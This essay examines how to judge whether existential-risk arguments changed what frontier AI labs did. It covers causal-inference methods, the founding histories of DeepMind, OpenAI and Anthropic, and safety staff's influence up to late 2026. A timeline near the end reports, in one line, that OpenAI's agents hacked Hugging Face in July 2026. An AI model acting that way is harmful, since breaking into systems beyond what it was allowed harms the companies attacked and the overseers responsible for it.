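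Suppose that Northlight at first plans no delay, a campaign group asks for 12 months and a professor asks for two. Northlight then delays by two months. The campaigners' distance from their ideal falls from 12 months to ten, and the professor's from two to zero, so each scores two. A simpler measure would use only the final distances. On that measure the professor succeeded completely and the campaigners did badly, although their demand may have made his look moderate. In *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall later used simulations and new lobbying data to show that the choice of measure affects the findings.

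All of these scores would be the same if a data-centre fire had caused Northlight to delay the model. Dahl called a related difficulty the problem of the chameleon. A senator who always predicts correctly how the majority will vote, and votes with it, will look like the most powerful person in the Senate. A commentator who recommends whatever the labs are about to do would also look powerful. Dür therefore expects preference attainment to overestimate influence.

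Measuring how far a lab moved from its first position can also miss influence. If safety groups had already helped decide whom Northlight hired, its first position would reflect their wishes and there would be no movement to measure. Campaigners may also use all their influence to stop things getting worse. The fact that the 2023 open letter did not bring about a pause is therefore only weak evidence that the letter had no effect, though it is no evidence that the letter had one.

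Dür mainly advises combining methods that err in opposite directions, but he admits that there is no obvious way to reconcile them when their results conflict. With so few labs and major decisions, errors are unlikely to cancel out across cases, so most of the evidence has to come from process tracing.

### Four tests for a causal claim

Evidence about a single decision varies greatly in strength. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) classifies it by four tests, which differ in whether a claim must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. The table applies these tests to the claim that the essay caused Northlight's delay.

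| Test | Effect of passing | Effect of failing | Example at Northlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Makes the claim slightly more likely | Makes it slightly less likely | The head of research follows the essay's author on social media |
| Hoop | Keeps the claim alive without confirming it | Eliminates it | Someone who shaped the decision met the essay's argument beforehand |
| Smoking gun | Confirms the claim | Weakens it somewhat | She told a colleague privately, before the decision, that she had meant to release the model until she read the essay |
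| Doubly decisive | Confirms the claim and eliminates its rivals | Eliminates it | A full and candid recording of the only discussion about the delay shows that the essay settled it |

A hoop test can quickly rule out a weak claim. If Northlight's managers decided on the delay in March and nobody there saw the essay until May, the essay did not cause the delay. Passing the test is much less informative, because the argument for existential risk is so well known at the frontier labs that nearly any claim about its influence will pass a test of whether people there had encountered it.

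The private message is a smoking-gun test. Finding it would be strong evidence that the essay had influence, but most people who change their minds never write such a message, so not finding it means little. Showing that the essay had no influence requires a failed hoop test or good evidence that Northlight would have delayed the model anyway. Doubly decisive evidence would settle the question, but evaluators rarely have any, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods.

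Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly. For example, the head of research might have sent her message to flatter a colleague who was a friend of the author. A reader who knew that would treat the message as little better than straw-in-the-wind evidence.

### A worked example

Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, points out that the four tests draw informally on Bayesian reasoning, a way of revising a probability as evidence comes in. One starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by the ratio of the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true to the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

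Suppose that the odds that the essay changed Northlight's decision start at 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. This is a judgement, perhaps based on how often such arguments had changed Northlight's plans before. Then a former employee releases an internal memo, written before the decision, that cites the essay's argument. Such a memo would have a probability of 0.6 if the essay had influenced the decision and 0.1 if it had not:

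1/3 × 0.6/0.1 = 2

The odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of influence, or 67 per cent. Northlight has also said publicly that it delayed the model because of the danger of biological weapons. A statement like that would have a probability of 0.8 if the essay had influenced the decision and 0.6 if it had not:

2 × 0.8/0.6 = 2.67

The final odds are 2.67 to 1, or about 73 per cent. The memo raised the estimate by 42 percentage points and the public statement by only six, because Northlight would probably have made the statement whether or not the essay changed its decision. A company that delays a model because the work is unfinished or its lawyers are worried still has good reason to talk about safety. Without the memo, the statement would have raised the estimate from 25 per cent to just 31. The statement would count for more if making it risked harming the company, for example if Northlight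 told investors just before a share sale that it was giving up revenue because of the essay.

The calculation treats the memo and the statement as independent, meaning that once we know whether the essay had influence, seeing either does not make the other more likely. This may be false. If the press office copied the statement from the memo, the statement adds no new information and the estimate should stay at 67 per cent. The mistake is worse with repeated statements. Treating ten press releases as independent, each with the same probabilities as the first, would multiply the odds by almost 18, even though one press officer might have written them all.

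By the same method, if an investigator could read every document at Northlight and found no such memo, the chance that the essay had influence would fall from 25 per cent to 13. But if outsiders had only a one in ten chance of seeing such a memo if it existed, their failure to find it would reduce the estimate only to about 24 per cent. Dür's warning about gaps in the evidence therefore applies especially to companies that keep their deliberations secret.

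These figures are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 9 would finish at 47 per cent on the same evidence. The exercise is useful mainly because it makes people say how likely their evidence would be if they were wrong.

### Rival explanations

In the calculation, the figures of 0.1 and 0.6 for a world without influence represent all the other reasons Northlight might have delayed the model and left the same evidence. There are at least six such reasons.

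| Rival explanation | What might have happened at Northlight | Evidence that would help to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A laboratory result alarmed both the essay's author and the head of research | She did not know about the result when she decided |
| Self-selection | She already feared biological weapons and read the essay for that reason | She had released similar models without these tests |
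| Commercial motive | The model was unfinished or would have taken sales from another product | Engineers had declared it ready, and sales staff objected to the delay |
| Regulation | A law required the tests, or officials threatened to require them | Northlight's lawyers had advised that it was free to release the model |
| Response to an incident | Someone had used an earlier model to plan an attack | Managers learned of the incident only after the decision |
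| Later rationalisation | Managers chose the delay for another reason and adopted the essay's language afterwards | Records from before the decision already give the essay's reason |

These explanations are sometimes compatible with the claim of influence. In a note he added in 2019, Collier recommends the work of Sherry Zaks, who showed that rival explanations can be compatible or overlap. A law might require tests because legislators had read the same essay, in which case the idea reached Northlight indirectly, through the law. People may also need an argument to interpret an incident. Without the essay, Northlight's managers might have treated a user's questions about toxins as a customer service matter. If reading about AI risk drew the head of research to the field, self-selection may only mean that the influence came earlier. A researcher has to decide whether the claim is about this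 essay's effect on this delay or about the effect of a body of ideas on the whole company.

The hardest cases have two causes that were each sufficient. Suppose that the head of research sincerely delayed the model because of the essay, but Northlight's lawyers would have insisted on the same two months anyway. By Dahl's definition the essay made no difference, since the delay would have happened without it. If the lawyers would have insisted on only one month, the essay accounts for the second month. If neither she nor the lawyers could have won the argument alone, the delay depended on both. Even if she reports her reasons honestly, her report is not enough to distinguish these cases, because it does not show what her colleagues would have done.

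### A checklist

Five checks cover most of what an outsider can hope to establish about whether an idea changed a lab's decision. They apply equally to claims that it did and claims that it did not.

1. Exposure: which of the people who shaped the decision had met the argument, and how? General familiarity with AI risk is weaker evidence than contact with the specific proposal that the lab adopted.
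2. Timing: did they meet it before they made up their minds? The date of the first internal plan matters more than the date of the announcement.
3. Stated reasons in private records: what did they tell one another before the decision? Emails and minutes from the time are better evidence than interviews years later, though people also write emails to protect themselves.
4. Cost borne: what did the lab give up? A delay that loses customers to a competitor is harder to explain by commercial motives than one that only gives engineers time to finish the model. A cheap concession can still be a result of influence, but it is harder to tell apart from public relations.
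5. The counterfactual: what would the lab have done without the argument? The best evidence is usually an earlier plan that it abandoned, its treatment of a similar model before anyone there had met the argument, or the behaviour of a comparable lab under the same laws and commercial pressures.

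## Did existential-risk arguments lead to the founding of the labs?

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all knew the argument for existential risk before they started their companies, so all three cases pass the checks on exposure and timing. It is harder to show that the argument motivated them, or that nobody would have built similar labs without it. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, because some of its founders' emails from 2015 are public, and weakest for DeepMind, whose chief founder had wanted to build intelligent machines since his teens.

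### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. At the time, few established scientists would discuss building a machine as intelligent as a person, let alone one that might destroy humanity. The astronomer Martin Rees worried about catastrophic risks himself, but according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, he placed two writers who predicted runaway machine intelligence at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it.

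Legg had taken the prospect seriously for years. He ended his 2008 doctoral thesis, on machine superintelligence, by urging people to prepare for such machines and so avert disaster. He told TIME that he used to bring up the timing and dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to see how people reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers". In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50 per cent and called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

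Legg's fear doesn't explain why he would help to build what he feared. Hassabis wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve other problems. He had programmed video games as a teenager, run a games company and taken a doctorate in neuroscience to find out what AI researchers could learn from the brain. He would probably have started an AI company even if he had never heard of existential risk, though perhaps without Legg.

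People who took the argument seriously made a clearer difference to DeepMind's fundraising. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes a talk Hassabis gave at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. Yudkowsky's institute ran this annual conference with money from the investor Peter Thiel. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel through the conference and secured his backing. Thiel's fund reportedly invested £1.4 million. Hassabis later said he had needed an investor contrarian enough to support an AGI company when professors were calling the idea hopeless.

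Thiel's investment in DeepMind is poor evidence that he wanted to make AI safer, because he also liked ambitious companies that other investors avoided. He has said that another DeepMind investor joked, on leaving a meeting, that he ought to shoot Hassabis because it was the last chance to save the human race. DeepMind's backers evidently knew the existential-risk argument when they chose to invest.

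Jaan Tallinn did have safety in mind when he invested in AI companies. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) traces his concern about AI to a four-hour meeting with Yudkowsky in March 2009. Tallinn began investing to "displace money that doesn't care". In an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he said that investing also gave him a voice inside the companies, and that he kept his stakes small to avoid speeding them up.

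Tallinn did not launch DeepMind, however. He has said that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He also served as a director (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, *Jaan Tallinn*). He could speak at board meetings, but his stake was too small to block the sale to Google in 2014.

### OpenAI

The argument reached OpenAI's founders through *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the case for existential risk at length. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he attended a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico that brought together AI researchers and people who worried about extinction. He then pledged $10 million for safety research.

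Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote a blog post on the subject a few weeks later, in February 2015. He said superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's book. In a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology. Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These acknowledgements are much better evidence of exposure than a shared acquaintance, because they connect named advocates with a text Altman wrote in the year he co-founded OpenAI.

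By May Altman wanted to build such a machine himself. In an email made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit. In June he proposed that the new lab create the first general AI, distribute its benefits widely and make safety "a first-class requirement". He suggested five overseers: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to all of it.

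These emails come close to passing a smoking-gun test, because Altman wrote them in private, before the decision, and gave the danger of AI as a reason to start a lab. He may have exaggerated his fear because he wanted Musk's money and knew what Musk feared, but even then the argument helped to secure OpenAI's best-known donor.

The emails also express a fear of Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. A person can fear that one company will monopolize a powerful technology without expecting human extinction. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and said it had a "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create.

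For Musk the two fears were connected. He says he fell out with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, after Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of machines. By his account, he objected to Google's lead because he thought Page did not care enough whether humanity survived. Nobody can know whether Musk would have funded a rival if he had feared only a monopoly.

The founders announced OpenAI in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion. Musk had pressed for a sum that would not look hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. The donors eventually gave much less. By OpenAI's count, Musk gave under $45 million and the others just over $90 million. They received no shares, so profit is unlikely to have motivated these first gifts. But by 2017, Musk wanted control as well as safety. According to OpenAI, he asked for majority ownership and the post of chief executive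 when the founders discussed a for-profit company that year.

### Altman and Yudkowsky on each other

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

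Altman knows better than almost anyone why he started OpenAI, but he was writing more than seven years later and was apparently teasing a man who wants the company shut down. What he wrote about OpenAI is consistent with his 2015 blog posts. The comparison with everyone else is hard to believe, because the researchers who made large neural networks work surely did more to bring AGI closer than any essayist.

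Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He says that researchers had begun to cooperate on the dangers of AI and that Musk turned the discussion into a contest over who would own the technology.

Bostrom's work gave the founders little reason to start another lab either. In a 2013 paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, he and two colleagues modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. In the model, each team can move faster by skimping on safety, and adding a team can make disaster more likely. OpenAI's founders accepted Bostrom's warning about superintelligence but still added another competitor. They could reply that Google was already racing, and that staying out would leave powerful AI to a company they distrusted.

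### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020 and started Anthropic weeks later. By then, Dario Amodei had known the argument for at least five years. He had read Altman's drafts and advised Open Philanthropy, and Semafor reports that Tallinn met him through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The first public explanation of the departure did not mention safety. Hospodářské noviny's *Výzkum, či byznys*, a Czech article from 2021, quotes the notice in which OpenAI told staff and journalists that Amodei and a handful of others planned a project with more emphasis on research. But OpenAI had little reason to publicize a dispute about safety. When Anthropic announced its first funding in May 2021, it said the money would help develop AI that people could better understand and control, according to Financial Express'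 *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026).

Anthropic's founders mostly agree in later accounts, including one to Vox in 2023, that they wanted a company that put safety first. Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's hope that Anthropic's existence would cause other organisations "to become more like us". Globes' Hebrew-language *שני אחים, עיתונאי ויזם* summarises a 2025 podcast in which he gave a vaguer reason, that the organisations where he had worked had not concentrated enough on the impact he wanted to have.

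A struggle over power and personal loyalty could also explain much of the departure. According to Sutskever's memo to OpenAI's directors, Amodei demanded to run all of the company's research. Globes reports that he and his sister had managed the other five founders at OpenAI, and that several of the seven had known one another for years. A team like that might follow its bosses out of any company after they lost an argument. Still, Amodei may have wanted control of the research because he thought his colleagues were careless, in which case the power struggle was partly about safety. No records comparable to the OpenAI emails of 2015 are known from the weeks before the seven left.

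Anthropic's first legal documents are mixed evidence that concern about existential risk motivated its founders. Willison (2026) found that the company's 2021 certificate promised responsible AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", a broad phrase that is not specific to AI risk. Later versions refer to humanity's "long term benefit". Neither phrase required the founders to give anything up. The documents for the first funding round are better evidence because they include a plan for a Long-Term Benefit Committee, which shows that the founders were preparing to share power over their own board.

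### The founders and effective altruism

Effective altruists were prominent among Anthropic's early staff and investors. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, a post on the movement's forum, notes that Amanda Askell, an early employee, was the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. The post adds that three of the movement's largest funders were early investors.

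It complains that Anthropic's leaders now play this down. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism", which she thought was "a bit of an outdated term". Her husband, Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, had recently joined Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who also disclaims the label, said in 2023 that some of the movement's ideas appealed to him, according to *Five things to know about Anthropic* in The New Indian Express.

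The Amodeis have had good reason to distance themselves from effective altruism since November 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX disgraced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, then the movement's most famous donor. The label also became a political liability. The New Indian Express reports that in September 2026 the Defense Department, which was in dispute with Anthropic, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". How the founders describe themselves now is therefore weak evidence of their motives in 2020.

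### Large stakes and little say

Two believers in effective altruism's case for AI safety led Anthropic's first two funding rounds, and the one who contributed more money had less say in the company's decisions.

| | Series A, May 2021 | Series B, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $124 million | $580 million |
| Lead investor | Jaan Tallinn | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Other investors | Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, among others | Tallinn and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, among others |
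| Known say in the company | Tallinn argued for a director of his choice, who joined the board | None through votes |

Bankman-Fried invested $500 million through FTX, which was 86 per cent of Anthropic's second funding round. *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic*, a forum discussion from the time of FTX's collapse, used a reported valuation of $4 billion to estimate that all the investors in that round together held about 14 per cent of the company. FTX's share would have been 12.5 per cent, far short of a majority even with ordinary voting rights.

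But FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes. Bankman-Fried had bought a claim on the company's future value, without any right to choose its directors. The shares therefore gave later buyers no power over the lab, though some people worried that they would after FTX went bankrupt. The New Indian Express puts the sale price at $884 million, but that covered only about two-thirds of the stake. FTX's administrators later sold the rest for roughly $450 million.

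Tallinn told Semafor that he had mixed feelings about his investment. He welcomed a lab that cared about safety, but he also thought "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed everyone up. He didn't take a board seat himself but argued for Muehlhauser, whom he considered "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". His investment therefore helped keep an existential-risk advocate on Anthropic's board for about three years.

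It did not get Tallinn the six-month pause he wanted in 2023. Anthropic did not sign the Future of Life Institute's letter, and its co-founder Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor. He still thought Anthropic was much more careful than other labs and believed it had held back its chatbot, Claude, over safety concerns, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be building such models.

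Tallinn has since said that Anthropic could have raised the same money from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better price, but that its founders did not want the profit motive to shape their early strategy. He has an interest in believing this, because otherwise his investment helped to create a danger he fears. But Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put tens of millions of dollars into the same round, so Anthropic did appeal to investors outside effective altruism. Tallinn is less sure whether having safety-minded investors helped Anthropic to recruit.

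Others in the safety community refused to invest in Anthropic. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong contributor, turned down an opportunity because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in work that he thought increased the risk. He also worried that a stake would bias him in the company's favour.

### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk registered xAI in March 2023, about two weeks before the pause letter appeared with his signature. He argued that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. That is an existential-risk argument for building a lab, although Musk was also competing with OpenAI, which he had left on bad terms. Sutskever gave a purer version of the same reason when he started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI. Both companies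 raised money from mainstream investors, with xAI raising $6 billion in May 2024 and Safe Superintelligence $1 billion that September. Andreessen Horowitz invested in both rounds, although its co-founder Marc Andreessen had publicly ridiculed the idea that AI might kill everyone.

### Would similar labs have formed anyway?

Somebody would almost certainly have built powerful language models even without existential-risk arguments. Google started its Brain research group in 2011 and Facebook opened an AI lab in 2013, both for ordinary commercial and scientific reasons. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Fear of extinction is also not known to have motivated the founding of later labs such as Mistral in Paris and DeepSeek in China.

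The existential-risk argument could still have changed when the labs were founded and what form they took. DeepMind needed a backer in 2010, two years before an image-recognition contest convinced investors that neural networks worked. Without Thiel and the conference, Hassabis might have started later or with less money. OpenAI is harder to imagine without the argument, because a nonprofit that aimed to build AGI, offered donors no return and promised to put humanity first would have been a strange choice for founders seeking profit. Sutskever and other researchers might have done similar work at Google, but Google had a search business to protect and was slow to release its own chatbots.

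The foundings also depended on one another. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly in reaction to Google's ownership of DeepMind. Anthropic's seven founders met or worked together at OpenAI, Sutskever came to Safe Superintelligence from OpenAI, and Musk created xAI after breaking with OpenAI. If the existential-risk argument was necessary for OpenAI's founding, it was probably necessary for the other three labs to exist in anything like their present form, even if each of the later founders also had personal reasons to leave. By the same reasoning, a sceptic who thinks Musk and Altman would have challenged Google anyway can discount the argument's role in all four foundings.

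Critics within the safety community conclude that people who believed the existential-risk argument sped up the technology they feared, first by making OpenAI's models much larger and then by starting competitors. Defenders reply that the technology would have been delayed only briefly without them, and that if everyone who worried about AI had stayed away, the people building it would have cared less about the danger. Both sides accept that the believers affected AI development, but they disagree about how much time the world would have gained without them and how it would have used that time.

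### An effect that the author opposed

An argument can cause an action that the person who made it wanted to prevent. For example, a campaigner who wants no companies racing to build AGI might publish an essay when one already exists, and the essay might lead worried readers to start a second. Lobbying researchers use preference attainment to measure how far an outcome moves towards a group's ideal. The campaigner would score minus one on this measure, because he wanted no such companies and the number rose from one to two. But the essay would have had influence by Robert Dahl's definition, because its readers would not otherwise have started the second company.

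Yudkowsky's relation to OpenAI looks much like this. His relation to DeepMind is less clear, because he was not always against building such systems. His institute began in 2000 aiming to create superintelligent AI itself, and he stressed the danger only later. In 2010 he may have preferred founders who understood the problem to those who did not.

Altman, Musk and Amodei were also existential-risk advocates, at least under the wide definition, and they got the labs they wanted by starting them themselves. These three fairly support the claim that believers in existential risk created the frontier labs. But Yudkowsky rejected the founders' conclusion that they should start labs, Bostrom's model gave reason to doubt it, and Tallinn had misgivings about the labs he funded. The existence of the labs therefore does not show that the wider safety community got its way.

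## Do employees from the safety community change what labs do?

Most people at the frontier labs who worry about existential risk are employees rather than founders or board members, so their managers can overrule or dismiss them. But they choose experiments and test models before release, and competitors would often be glad to hire them. The best evidence of how much influence this gives them comes from OpenAI's treatment of one safety team in 2023 and 2024, and from events at OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026.

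### How many there are

Labs use "safety" to describe work ranging from filtering abusive messages to studying whether a model might deceive its makers, so any count of safety staff depends on the definition. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, told Fortune that summer that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of AGI and that about 16 remained. Thirty people would have been 4 per cent of OpenAI's staff of roughly 770 in November 2023, and a smaller share by the following summer because the company was growing fast.

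MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, reported in 2025 that about four-fifths of its earlier alumni still worked in the field. That figure includes people at universities and nonprofits, so it does not show how many joined labs or what share of the labs' researchers they make up. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, advertises safety jobs at the labs. Even complete hiring records would not show its effect on hiring, because some of the people who found jobs through its website would have applied anyway.

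A staff letter called "Pacing the Frontier" provides firmer numbers, though they measure support for a proposal rather than membership of a community. In July 2026 its signatories asked the American government to help develop ways of slowing AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count that divides signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Employer | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
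|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The Google figure is probably too high, because the signatures came from across Google while the employee count seems to cover only DeepMind. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed, guessed that 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees had signed, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Given the 1,386 signatures she counted, her guess would imply at most about 17,000 employees, but the three employers in the table have about 26,000 in total. Her guess may be more accurate for technical staff.

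The signatories were not all safety researchers. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the launch-day list, includes recruiters, salespeople and 267 anonymous employees. The letter warned that AI might advance beyond human control but did not mention extinction, so signing it does not by itself show that someone is an existential-risk advocate.

Some signatories have a documented history in the safety community. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Evan Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before he joined Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in 2025, some months after his former colleague Holden Karnofsky joined to work on the company's safety policy.

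People also leave the labs for organisations that scrutinise them. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, started an evaluation project there that became METR. Kokotajlo now runs a group that forecasts how AI will develop. Jacob Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee and resigned about six weeks later.

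### What an employee can do

In 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei, Shane Legg and two colleagues, who wanted a way to give machines goals that are hard to write down, showed how to train an AI system from people's judgements about which of two behaviours they preferred. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. The researchers' choice of project clearly changed what labs do, but it also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell, and so may have hastened the development of the AI systems they feared. Christiano has argued that the work sped up AI only slightly and that better safety methods depended on it.

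Employees who test models have less freedom, because executives set the deadlines. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI gave its testers about a week to check GPT-4o and planned the launch party before it knew the results. Staff who draft a lab's frontier safety policy can decide in advance which tests a model must pass, though executives can rewrite the policy.

Skilled employees can also influence a lab by refusing to work there. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. He writes that after a few had done so, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the method but points out that candidates may cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which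 would mislead rivals about its importance. Amodei also has a reason to tell this story, since it supports his case for running a leading lab.

Employees' threats to leave are strongest when many people make them at once, as when almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in November 2023 to get Sam Altman back. Thirty safety researchers can't threaten a company with collapse, and an executive who wants to move quickly may not mind losing them.

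Speaking publicly has changed a lab's policy at least once. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise within days. It had kept the policy until the story appeared, so publicity explains the reversal much better than a change of heart does. The following month, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection against retaliation if they warned the public about AI (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

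### Can the lab change its staff?

Labs can also influence their employees. A researcher who joins to make a company safer soon has colleagues she likes, a salary, and shares that rise in value if the company succeeds. She may come to think that her employer is more careful than its rivals and that its work should therefore continue. This is plausible, but as hard to prove as the influence of an essay.

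Comparing staff opinions over time can be misleading, because people who lose faith in a lab tend to leave it. Suppose 15 of OpenAI's 30 AGI safety staff distrusted the company, and 14 of those 15 resigned. The share of doubters would fall from half to one in 16 without anyone changing their mind.

Some lab employees still fear that AI will cause human extinction. Mikita Balesni wrote while at OpenAI that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, holds a similar view. If working at a lab changes employees' beliefs, it may mainly change what they think should be done about the danger.

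Advocates disagree about whether to take jobs at the labs. Those in favour argue that the labs will build the technology anyway, that the best models for safety research are inside them, and that someone less worried would otherwise take the job. When Carlsmith moved to Anthropic, he said he did not think any company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for superintelligence, but he expected to do more good inside the company than outside it.

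Opponents reply that talented people speed up a lab's work and make it more respectable, whatever their job titles. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, asked 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI. The charity kept advertising those related to safety and security. This compromise assumes that safety jobs can be separated from the rest of the business, and the history of ChatGPT's training method gives some reason to doubt that. However, a boycott would work only if the people who stayed away were hard to replace, and such people could also have had considerable influence inside the lab.

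### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to solve within four years the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI. Ilya Sutskever and Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over those four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it referred to OpenAI's computing power in July 2023. If the total quadrupled, the team's share would shrink to 5 per cent. OpenAI also did not say how much the team would get in the first year, so managers could keep postponing most of it without formally breaking the promise.

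Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never come close to receiving 20 per cent. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips, and that nobody had given it a clear method for calculating that share. Leike resigned that month, on almost the same day as Sutskever. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had much more to do.

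OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes this as a familiar pattern at technology companies, which create a team of idealists, break it up after it causes trouble and announce that its work is now everyone's responsibility. In August John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over the company's alignment research, left for Anthropic, where Leike already worked.

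The team's leaders had enough influence to get OpenAI to publicly promise them computing power, but not enough to get the full amount. Computing power was scarce, and every chip the team used was one that OpenAI could not use for a product or a new model. The reports of refused requests are therefore stronger evidence of the team's influence than the original announcement, because granting those requests would have meant taking chips from other work. The team may still have made a difference with less than the promised 20 per cent. It published research and gave grants to outsiders, and OpenAI might have spent even less on the problem without it.

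The resignations themselves may have had some effect. OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee 11 days after Leike's public criticism. But it had other reasons to create the committee, including the start of training for a new frontier model. Altman was also a member at first.

### The summer and autumn of 2026

Employees had more allies in 2026, and events moved quickly:

| Date | Event |
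|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 21 July | Two safety nonprofits begin a three-week pilot review inside OpenAI |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| Early September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress and promises to embed outside evaluators; Altman promises the same |
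| 25 September | By this date OpenAI has paused work on its most capable models again |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| About 1 October | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR has started work inside the company |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors |
| 30 November | Amodei reveals that Anthropic has delayed training its next model |

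The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It was unusual for staff pressure because some company leaders signed it too. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei, several of Anthropic's co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The letter asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but Nolan notes that it did not ask any company to slow down at the time.

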